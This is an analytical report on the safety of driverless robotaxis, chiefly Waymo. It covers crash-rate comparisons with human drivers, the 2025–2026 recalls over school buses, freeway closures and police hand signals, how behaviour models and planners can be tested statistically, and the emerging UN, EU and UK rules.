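Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. The institute compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with roughly 222 billion human miles in the same four cities and years. Counting only crashes serious enough to report to the police, Waymo's cars had 1.28 per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis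 crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Austin was the only city where Waymo's rate was higher than the human one.

### How much depends on the human baseline

Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. The Institute's human rate of 4.06 is only slightly higher, although it includes crashes without injuries. The two baselines must therefore differ in the roads and years they cover, or in how they adjust for unreported crashes.

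If human drivers had half as many injury crashes as Waymo assumes, its cars would still have 64% fewer than human drivers. The two rates would be equal only if the human rate Waymo assumes were more than five times too high.

Other criticisms concern what the comparison covers. An earlier version of Waymo's data page specifies that the human benchmarks are for surface streets, so they are a poor guide to freeway driving. Analysts cited by Quartz point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Beating that average is a gain for public safety, but it does not show that the planner makes better decisions than a sober, attentive driver. The count also leaves out crashes between two other cars whose drivers were trying to get around a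 stationary robotaxi.

These results should not be extended to other fleets, such as Amazon's Zoox, which carries passengers in Las Vegas, or the robotaxi services run by Tesla and several Chinese companies. When Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in each car and could intervene, so crashes from that period reflect the software and the employee together. A fair comparison between fleets would need miles driven without such an employee, the same definition of a crash, and the crash rate of human drivers on the same streets as each fleet. Without those local human rates, a fleet's crash rate in a Chinese city cannot be compared with one in Phoenix, because traffic and reporting rules differ.

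### Recalls and investigations

Most of the failures that led regulators to act in 2025 and 2026 caused no crash. The table separates crashes, rule-breaking and obstruction (cars blocking traffic). Recalling a driverless fleet usually means updating its software, since the operator owns the cars.

| Case | Kind of failure | Vehicles covered | Reported collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, recall of December 2025 | rule-breaking | 3,067 | none |
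| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | obstruction | – | – |
| Child near a school, investigation of January 2026 | crash | – | one, minor injuries |
| Freeway construction zones, recall of July 2026 | rule-breaking | 3,871 | not stated |
| School buses, recall query of November 2026 | rule-breaking | 2,895 | – |
| Closed freeway lanes, recall of November 2026 | rule-breaking | 4,488 | none |
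| Manual traffic control, recall of November 2026 | crash | 4,488 | one |

Press reports give different vehicle counts for the two November recalls. Rivers (2026) gives 4,488, the whole driverless fleet, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Hale (2026) gives the same number for the closed-lane recall in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871. That is the number in the July filing, so the reporter probably took it from there.

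### Why cars drove past school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation into a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA (2025), the car had steered around a stopped bus and passed its extended stop arm while students were getting off on the other side. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened, given how many miles the fleet was driving.

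In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its cars sometimes drove on after stopping for a school bus. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes determined that a stopped car was in the school bus's way, so the car drove on to clear the road.

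These cars detected the bus and responded to it, but they wrongly predicted what it was about to do. The error led to a violation because the cars ranked clearing the way above staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. Waymo's fix changed the ranking so that clearing the way no longer comes first. A new prediction method could lower the average forecast error and still cause this fault.

The failure was also rare enough for test drives to miss. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo had updated every car by 17 November. The fleet drove about 18 million miles in that time, based on NHTSA's figure of roughly two million miles a week. Waymo knows of 12 citations linked to the fault, or about one per 1.5 million miles, although some violations probably went unrecorded. Injury crashes in the table above occurred at about the same rate.

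In Austin, the school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it would. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

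Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, so on 6 November 2026 the agency opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy was adequate. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026). Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour further and had received no citations since March. The query does not establish that the fix failed, and the later incidents may have had a different cause.

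*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who advise the cars from a distance. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

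The car first made the right decision, then received a wrong answer from a human agent. The public record does not show why the car needed human input, how clearly the agent could see the lights, or whether the car would have remained stopped if its estimate had been more certain. The planner seems to have given the answer a lot of weight. Because a mistaken "no" could have put a child at risk, while a mistaken "yes" would only have caused a short wait, a planner could reasonably require more evidence before acting on a "no".

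### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the company's account of what went wrong the following spring. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking off a closed lane.

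Waymo attributes the May entries to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first would be a failure to see or understand the scene, and the second a bad choice of action. The filing does not establish how many cars made each error, or what the other hazards were.

The remedy addressed both by improving recognition of construction zones, ranking them above other freeway hazards, and making cars slow down if they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and let remote staff help more. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every car had the new software by 29 June.

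The cars kept entering closed lanes. Rivers reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three appear to involve the cars that entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. A day later, police on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass the patrol cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

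California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company also restricted freeway driving in its other markets and continued testing with a specialist in the car. Waymo filed the two new recalls on 19 November and was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

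There were 13 entries in the two groups that led to the July recall and 11 in the autumn, but these counts alone aren't enough to judge whether the June update had any effect. The fleet grew between the two periods, and comparing rates would also require the number of freeway miles driven and the number of closures the cars came across in each period.

The traffic break looks like a failure to understand the scene. A planner could detect every patrol car and forecast its speed correctly, but still treat the cars as slow vehicles to overtake because it didn't recognise that the officers were driving slowly to keep everyone behind them. This explanation is inferred from the car's behaviour, as Waymo has not published a technical one.

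### Hand signals, flooded roads and dark traffic lights

The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision. A Waymo car was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver who has been told to wait keeps waiting when a lorry passes in front of the officer. The published description fits two explanations of what happened in the car. It may have lost the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, which would be a failure of memory more than of detection, or it may have kept the instruction but wrongly treated it as no longer applying. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

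The recall over flooded roads is a clearer example of a failure that better detection would not fix. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that, on faster roads, a car might detect a flooded lane it could not safely cross and slow down without stopping.

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had gone out. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff for confirmation, and that the outage caused a surge in these requests. If so, the cars' software had interpreted the scene fairly well, and the delay came from waiting for remote confirmation. Dozens of cars waiting at the same time can block a neighbourhood's traffic, including fire engines, even though one car waiting a minute is only a nuisance.

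### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, during school drop-off, a driverless Waymo car hit a child two blocks from an elementary school in Santa Monica. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby (NHTSA, 2026). The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries.

Waymo said in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026) that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. Waymo's model predicts that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the car's reaction made the crash much less severe.

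That comparison begins when the child appears, so it leaves out how fast the car should have been going beforehand. Suppose the child had appeared at the same distance, the car had reacted as quickly, and it had braked just as hard from a lower speed. It would have stopped in time from

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9 \text{ mph}.$$

By this rough calculation, driving about 1 mph slower could have prevented the contact. The car's sensors could not be expected to detect a child hidden behind an SUV, but the school, the crossing guard and the parked cars were all evidence that a child might run out. NHTSA is investigating how the system is meant to behave near schools, including its choice of speed. The public record does not yet show whether the planner had slowed down because of the children or was driving at its usual speed for that street.

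### How few crashes and repeated odd errors can coexist

A crash usually requires both a mistake and someone in the way. A car that illegally passes a school bus hits nobody if no child is crossing, and if one is, the car may still brake in time. Waymo notes in its school-bus filing that its cars could still detect and avoid people while driving past.

The absence of crashes is still weak evidence that such mistakes are harmless. Schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 passes, apparently without an injury. Even if each pass had an 11% chance of hurting a child, the chance of no injuries in 25 passes would be about one in twenty. By the same calculation, the risk for the 11 autumn entries into closed lanes could be as high as 24% per entry. The real risks are probably far lower, but these counts are too small to show that.

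Computers and people also tend to fail in different situations. Alcohol, fatigue and phones do not affect a planner, so it can avoid many common crashes even if it understands unusual scenes no better than a person does. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 90 of them from inattention, speeding or alcohol. If a fleet avoids 88 of those 90 but has the other ten and five of a new kind, it has 17 crashes. The total falls by 83%, and the new kind would be hard to spot in it.

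The errors repeat because every car runs nearly the same software. One confused human driver might go through a gap in the cones while the next does not. If the planner makes this mistake, each robotaxi sent that way is likely to repeat it until someone intervenes, as the groups of five, seven and three suggest. These clusters make the fleet look worse than its average risk, but they are also dangerous because road workers could face several cars in quick succession. The shared software also makes repairs easier, since one update can correct every car.

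Other people on the road can also prevent a crash, for example when a patrol officer moves over to block the shoulder. Published crash counts do not show how often this happens, but data on hard braking by nearby vehicles would give some idea.

### What belongs to the planner and what to the service

The crash figures measure the whole service, including the planner, the remote staff, the maps and the company's decisions about where and when to drive. Remote staff only advise the car, but their answers can determine what it does next.

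Remote help could hide most of a planner's mistakes. Suppose a car meets a confusing scene every 1,000 miles and would choose wrongly in one case in ten. Without help, it would make a serious mistake every 10,000 miles. If remote staff caught 95% of these mistakes, the public would see one every 200,000 miles. Passengers benefit from the lower rate, but the higher rate describes the planner, and it matters again whenever the staff are overloaded, as in the power cut, or mistaken, as with the Austin bus.

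Restricting where cars drive can make a driverless service safer without changing the planner. When Waymo takes its cars off freeways, for example, they cannot enter closed freeway lanes. Routing around planned closures is also sensible, but it leaves less evidence of how the cars would handle an unannounced one. A baseline from the same streets corrects for some of this selection, but not fully for differences in weather, time of day or the operator's choice of routes.

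The planner also changes during the period the figures cover. Most of the 271 million miles were driven before the latest release, so they cannot reveal a fault it introduced. Similarly, the more than 100 million miles Waymo had driven by July 2025 could not reveal the school-bus problem that arrived with the August update. Crash counts by software version would help, as would the number of remote requests per thousand miles and the share of answers that changed the car's plan. For failures like those on the freeways, Waymo could also publish what the car detected, what it predicted others would do and which alternatives it rejected, so that outsiders could tell whether it missed a cone or made a bad decision.

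## What a behaviour model must achieve before its decisions can be trusted

A developer has no crash record for a new planner when deciding whether to release it. Much of the evidence comes from simulation, where a behaviour model controls the other road users. Many planners also use a behaviour model to choose their actions. An error in a behaviour model can therefore cause a bad decision on the road or hide one in testing.

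### Correct probabilities for rare actions

Planners often weigh a small chance of disaster against a small but certain penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for slowing down for a pedestrian and 10,000 for hitting one. If slowing down prevents the collision, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision is above 1 in 10,000. If the behaviour model estimates that chance as 1 in 100,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000, the planner will wrongly choose not to slow down every time.

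A behaviour model is calibrated if the events it gives a 1% probability happen 1% of the time. Ordinary training does little to ensure this for rare events. If pedestrians step out with probability $p = 0.001$ and the model gives $q = 0.0001$, the average loss rises by only

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \approx 0.0023 - 0.0009 = 0.0014.$$

A direct test of the model is to collect the encounters in which it gave a pedestrian about a 1 in 1,000 chance of stepping into the road, and count how many did. Measuring the true rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 pedestrians who stepped out, which at that rate requires about 100,000 encounters.

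The developer has to check a behaviour model's calibration in each kind of situation that matters, because a model can be calibrated on average and still be wrong in some of them. Suppose 50 of 10,000 pedestrians step into the road: 40 of the 1,000 who face it and 10 of the 9,000 who do not. A model that gives every pedestrian a probability of 0.5% is perfectly calibrated overall, but 4% of those facing the road step out, which is eight times the model's estimate.

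The usual benchmarks do not check any of this, since minADE ignores probabilities and Waymo's realism score uses only 32 simulations per scene. Collision rates suggest that some models are far from accurate. According to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, road users simulated by two leading entries in Waymo's 2024 challenge collided in 5–6% of scenes, while the recorded ones rarely or never did. The paper's self-play agents had a collision rate of 0.44%, but they learned to avoid crashes, so this does not show that they make the same mistakes as people, or make them as often.

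### Joint forecasts that account for the car's own action

When two cars approach a gap with room for one, the forecast should rarely send both through. A developer can check this by comparing the rate of conflicts in forecast pairs with the rate in real pairs. Token-based and diffusion models avoid such conflicts much better than models that forecast each car separately, but small errors still build up over time. Rahmani and colleagues list stability over long simulations and consistent interaction among the requirements that earlier surveys did not fully address. Even a strong self-play model falls short of human driving on Waymo's 2023 realism test. *TerraZero* reports a score of 0.632 for its simulated road users and 0.722 for the recorded humans. Speed is one of the model's weakest components, at 0.27 compared with 0.56 for the humans.

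The model also has to forecast how other drivers will respond if the ego vehicle merges, a requirement Rahmani and colleagues call "counterfactual validity under intervention". Recorded merges overstate how often drivers yield, because people tend to merge when they expect to be let in. The best test is to vary the car's behaviour at random, within safe limits, and compare the responses with the forecast. About 30 randomised merges would usually be enough to tell a true yielding rate of 80% from a forecast of 95%. Rare responses need far more merges. If one driver in 1,000 speeds up to close the gap, it takes about 3,000 merges to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Recordings cannot replace such trials, so it is largely unknown how well current models meet this requirement.

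### Recognising hazards early

A correct forecast is useful only if the car still has time to act on it. Developers can measure how long before each near miss the forecast changed, and how often it changed when no danger followed. False alarms are hard to avoid because hazards are rare. If one scene in 10,000 contains a real hazard, a model that detects 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other scenes produces about 100 false alarms for every hazard it detects. Emergency braking at every alarm would be dangerous, but easing off the accelerator would be fine, so the car's response has to be proportional to the probability of a hazard.

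Current planners often respond too late or not at all. In the probing experiments on two small planners, a strong warning signal appeared mainly in the last second before a crash. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) tried to improve the response of two camera-based planners. They staged conflicts in recorded scenes by moving a vehicle onto a collision course, and paired each conflict with a trajectory that avoids the crash. They then retrained the planners on 100 of these scenes mixed with 100 ordinary ones.

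In a separate closed-loop test, SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. UniAD improved only modestly, although it had made large gains in open-loop tests. SparseDrive chooses from a fixed set of trajectory templates, and Theocharous and colleagues had added nine evasive ones to the original 18. Some of its earlier crashes may therefore have happened because the original templates included no suitable manoeuvre, even if it detected the danger in time.

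### Rule-breakers and people who direct traffic

A model trained on ordinary traffic learns that drivers stop at red lights, but it must also assign a realistic probability to the rare cases when they don't. Gigaflow and TerraZero include reckless drivers or jaywalkers in training, but engineers chose how often they appear. Comparing those frequencies with counts from real junctions would show whether the planner was trained with a realistic mix of road users.

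Police officers, road workers and crossing guards pose a different problem because their instructions override the normal rules. nuPlan gives a planner the positions and sizes of road users, so the planner has no information about a raised hand. A suitable test would have an officer wave the car through a red light or stop it at a green one, and then hide the officer behind a passing lorry. Waymo's November 2026 recall over manual traffic control suggests that even a widely deployed system can fail when the officer is hidden.

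### New places and changed habits

To test transfer to new places, developers can leave a whole city out of the training data and run the calibration test there. Results so far are fairly encouraging, since SMART and TerraZero both lost little realism in places they had not trained on. Unusual scenes are harder. The agents in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* were only partly robust to scenes outside their training distribution. A few minutes of extra training nearly solved those scenes, but engineers can do this only for scenes they know about beforehand.

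These tests compare different places, not different years, so they provide no evidence about streets where people have got used to driverless cars. If pedestrians learn that the cars always stop, a model trained on older recordings will underestimate how often people step into the road. Repeating the calibration test on the same streets every few months would reveal such a change, as long as the results separate encounters with driverless cars from those with human drivers.

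### Knowing when a forecast is unreliable

No model will cover every situation, so the planner needs a warning when a forecast is likely to be wrong. One common method is to train several networks and compare their forecasts. If five networks estimate the probability that a pedestrian will step out at 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 30%, the average is about 7%, but the disagreement is also a reason to slow down. However, networks trained on the same recordings can agree on a wrong forecast. A fair test therefore uses kinds of scenes absent from the training data and checks whether the model's largest errors come with its strongest warnings.

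EU law requires something similar, but mainly for the driving environment. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a fully automated car to recognise when it is leaving the conditions it was designed for. Its examples include rain, fog, darkness and missing lane markings, but not unfamiliar human behaviour.

### What a planner can do without explicit forecasts

Self-play planners such as TerraZero choose actions without producing a forecast, and other planners can also replace some forecasts with cautious driving.

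| Requirement | Alternative to an explicit forecast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rare actions | keep a worst-case safety distance | the car would crawl past every pedestrian |
| Joint forecasts | stay safe with respect to each road user separately | the car misses gaps that people would open |
| Responses to the car | start gently and be ready to back out | the car must still read the reaction correctly |
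| Early recognition | slow down near schools and parked cars | the delay applies even when no one is there |
| Officials | fixed rules for signals, or remote staff | perception can miss a signal, and staff can be wrong |
| New places and habits | train in varied traffic and restrict where the car drives | the training may leave out local habits |
| Unreliable forecasts | slow down in scenes unlike the training data | a familiar-looking scene can still mislead |

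Early recognition is the easiest requirement to replace, because driving more slowly gives the car more time even if the forecast is poor. Understanding officials is the hardest, since a car can't work out what an officer wants it to do by keeping a safe distance. Simulation still needs a good behaviour model in every case, because a reckless planner could otherwise look safe.

### From a simulated score to a crash rate

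On nuPlan's ordinary scenes, TerraZero scores 99.02 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. If the missing 0.98% meant that the car crashed in 0.98% of the 15-second scenes, it would have one crash every

$$\frac{15 \text{ seconds}}{0.0098} \approx 1{,}530 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 25 minutes. For human drivers, Cruise's *Human ridehail crash rate benchmark* gives one crash per 15,414 miles in San Francisco, which is about 24,800 km, or 830 hours at 30 km/h. By this calculation TerraZero would crash about 2,000 times as often as a person.

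That comparison is only illustrative. nuPlan's scenes cover 14 selected types of situation equally, while the human figure covers everything that happened on the road. The simulated vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), and some scenes are faulty from the start. Hitting an object such as a traffic cone loses only half a point, so the number of collisions could be up to twice as high. However, the score excludes crashes that other road users cause, which the human benchmark includes.

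The same table in *TerraZero* shows how misleading the calculation can be. The recorded human path, which cannot react to the simulated traffic, scores 85.69. By the same calculation, that score would mean one crash every 105 seconds.

Human benchmarks also vary. The national figure for the United States is one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, about 32 times the distance per crash in San Francisco. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human driver benchmarks* (2023) explains that police reports cover only the more damaging or injurious crashes, whereas the San Francisco study aimed to measure all crashes by ride-hail drivers on dense, slow streets. A planner would look far more dangerous than it is if a developer compared its minor scrapes with the national figure, and far safer than it is if the developer compared its serious crashes with the San Francisco figure.

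### The rule of three

Suppose a planner drives $N$ kilometres without a crash. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-\lambda N}$. This chance falls below 5% once

$$\lambda > \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N},$$

so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than $3/N$. To show that a planner is at least as good as a benchmark of one crash per 24,800 km, it has to drive 74,400 km without a crash. If it has one crash, the required distance rises to about 118,000 km.

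The table applies the rule to a test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 12 hours a day at 30 km/h. The third row uses a rate of one fatal crash per million hours of human driving, from the original paper on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The last row uses an indicative target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour from the EU regulation.

| Event | Benchmark | Driving needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
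|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash, San Francisco | 1 per 24,800 km | 74,400 km | 2 days |
| Police-reported crash, US | 1 per 800,000 km | 2.4 million km | 67 days |
| Fatal crash, human drivers | 1 per million hours | 3 million hours | 7 years |
| Death, EU target | 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 68 years |

Driving for 30 million hours at 30 km/h would cover 900 million km, about twice the distance Waymo had driven without anyone at the wheel by June 2026. A developer therefore cannot prove a low death rate by test driving before release.

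Even a good planner can fail such a test. One that is exactly as safe as the benchmark has a 5% chance of covering the distance without a crash, and one that is ten times safer has a 74% chance. The rule also assumes that the test roads are representative and that crashes are independent. Errors in shared software break the second assumption because they can affect many cars on the same day.

### What an update does to the evidence

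Strictly, the count starts again whenever the software changes, because an update can introduce new faults, as Waymo's school-bus problem showed. Retraining a neural network increases this risk because it can slightly change every decision the planner makes.

A developer can keep some of the old evidence by running both versions on the same scenes and focusing on those where they act differently. Suppose the versions differ once per 1,000 km, and the update should add no more than one crash per million km. The new version may then crash in at most one of every 1,000 situations where they differ. By the rule of three, 3,000 such situations without a crash would be enough, compared with 3 million km of new driving.

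The saving depends on finding all the important differences, including any that build up over a long drive. It also depends on a realistic simulator, because a behaviour model whose drivers react too quickly could make a dangerous change look safe. Road data can reveal such mistakes later. The EU regulation requires cars to record which software version was running at each collision or emergency manoeuvre, so that investigators can separate these events by version.

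### Reference drivers

Crash rates are weak evidence of whether a particular decision was reasonable. Engineers can judge that by asking what a good driver would have done in the same situation. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, includes a model of a competent driver for cases such as another car cutting in. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach its full strength of 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². If this driver could have avoided a crash, the automated system should avoid it too.

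The EU regulation for fully automated vehicles sets a stricter limit, based on what a machine can do. Its values for cut-ins match the formula

$$t = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $t$ is the shortest time to collision at which the car must still avoid a crash, and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is how much faster it is than the vehicle cutting in. For a car with belted passengers, the braking rate $\beta$ is 6 m/s², the reaction time $\rho$ is 0.1 seconds and the time to reach full braking $\tau$ is 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 30 km/h, the limit is 0.94 seconds. With the values of the human model in Regulation 157, the same formula gives 2.0 seconds. The real difference is smaller, because the modelled human starts judging the risk when the other car begins to drift out of its lane.

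Waymo's reference driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict". It represents a sober driver who never looks away, and who is therefore better than the average driver. The model bases its reaction time on surprise, so it responds more slowly to a conflict that develops gradually. Waymo can simulate the same conflict with its own software and with NIEON, and compare whether each crashes and how hard.

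Both models set a standard for the response to a conflict but not for the choices that led to it, such as the car's speed past a school. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a broader standard. According to the UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the authority defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, and it would compare the car's behaviour with several standards for human driving. This kind of assessment can cover speed and observation, but it depends more on the assessor's judgement.

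### Safety cases

Since no single test is enough, developers increasingly write a safety case, a structured argument that links safety claims to evidence. For an unprotected left turn, one claim might be that the car never forces an oncoming driver to brake hard. The argument would be that the planner leaves the driver enough time to react. The evidence would include simulated turns and measurements of real drivers' reaction times. A reviewer can challenge a specific step, for example by showing that the simulated drivers react faster than real ones.

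A safety case, in which a company argues that its cars are safe, is a more realistic way to handle rare events than a mileage target because it combines road data with simulation, design rules and plans for monitoring the cars after release. Its weakness is that the company may leave out hazards it has not thought of, which can easily include those missing from the behaviour model.

### What the law requires in late 2026

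In June 2026, the United Nations adopted global rules that require automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test methods, continuous monitoring after release and on-board data storage. *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) gives the central principle of the January draft as freedom from "unreasonable safety risk".

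Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft rules as centred on the safety case instead of a single performance metric. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the "competent and careful" standard, which they could do using reference drivers, lists of good behaviours or both. This flexibility suits a technology that is still changing, but it also lets two manufacturers meet the same standard with quite different evidence.

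The UN has two texts, a global technical regulation and UN Regulation 185. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of it in July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted in late January 2027 at the earliest.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for at least the level of "careful and competent human drivers". The UK Government published ten draft principles in June 2026. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) notes that the consultation closed on 9 September. The draft rejects a higher standard, partly because nobody has defined one that regulators could measure. Vehicles would be assessed on behaviours such as anticipating hazards and interacting well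 with others. The Government expects that if each vehicle shows these behaviours, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as careful human drivers. This is plausible for common situations, but an assessment would have to be extremely long to reveal a fault that appears once in a million kilometres.

The EU regulation, which already applies, requires cars to anticipate the actions of other road users, including hidden pedestrians, and to interact safely with police and road workers. It also contains simple behaviour models. In its model of a car turning across oncoming traffic, for example, oncoming drivers react in 1.5 seconds and brake at no more than 3 m/s². With these values, an oncoming driver travelling at 50 km/h can stop before the crossing point only if it is at least 3.8 seconds away at that speed.

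Some fixed criteria can give odd results. One requires a car to reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h if a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. A car that slows from 50 to 30 km/h before impact passes, but one that slows from 27 to 9 km/h fails, even though the second crash is far less dangerous. The separate requirement to anticipate hidden pedestrians should discourage the higher speed, but it sets no numerical threshold.

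The EU also limits most fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift this limit with automated valet parking, where cars move very slowly. If 1,500 cars drove 12 hours a day, they would need more than four and a half years without a death to show that they meet the EU's indicative target. In practice, manufacturers have to use other measures, which the regulation allows.

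The United States has no equivalent federal approval before release. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, NHTSA investigates defects and oversees recalls, and states such as California can restrict where driverless cars operate. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists the United States among the supporters of the new UN framework. Until US law includes such rules, federal regulators will mostly judge a planner's decisions after it has made them on public roads.
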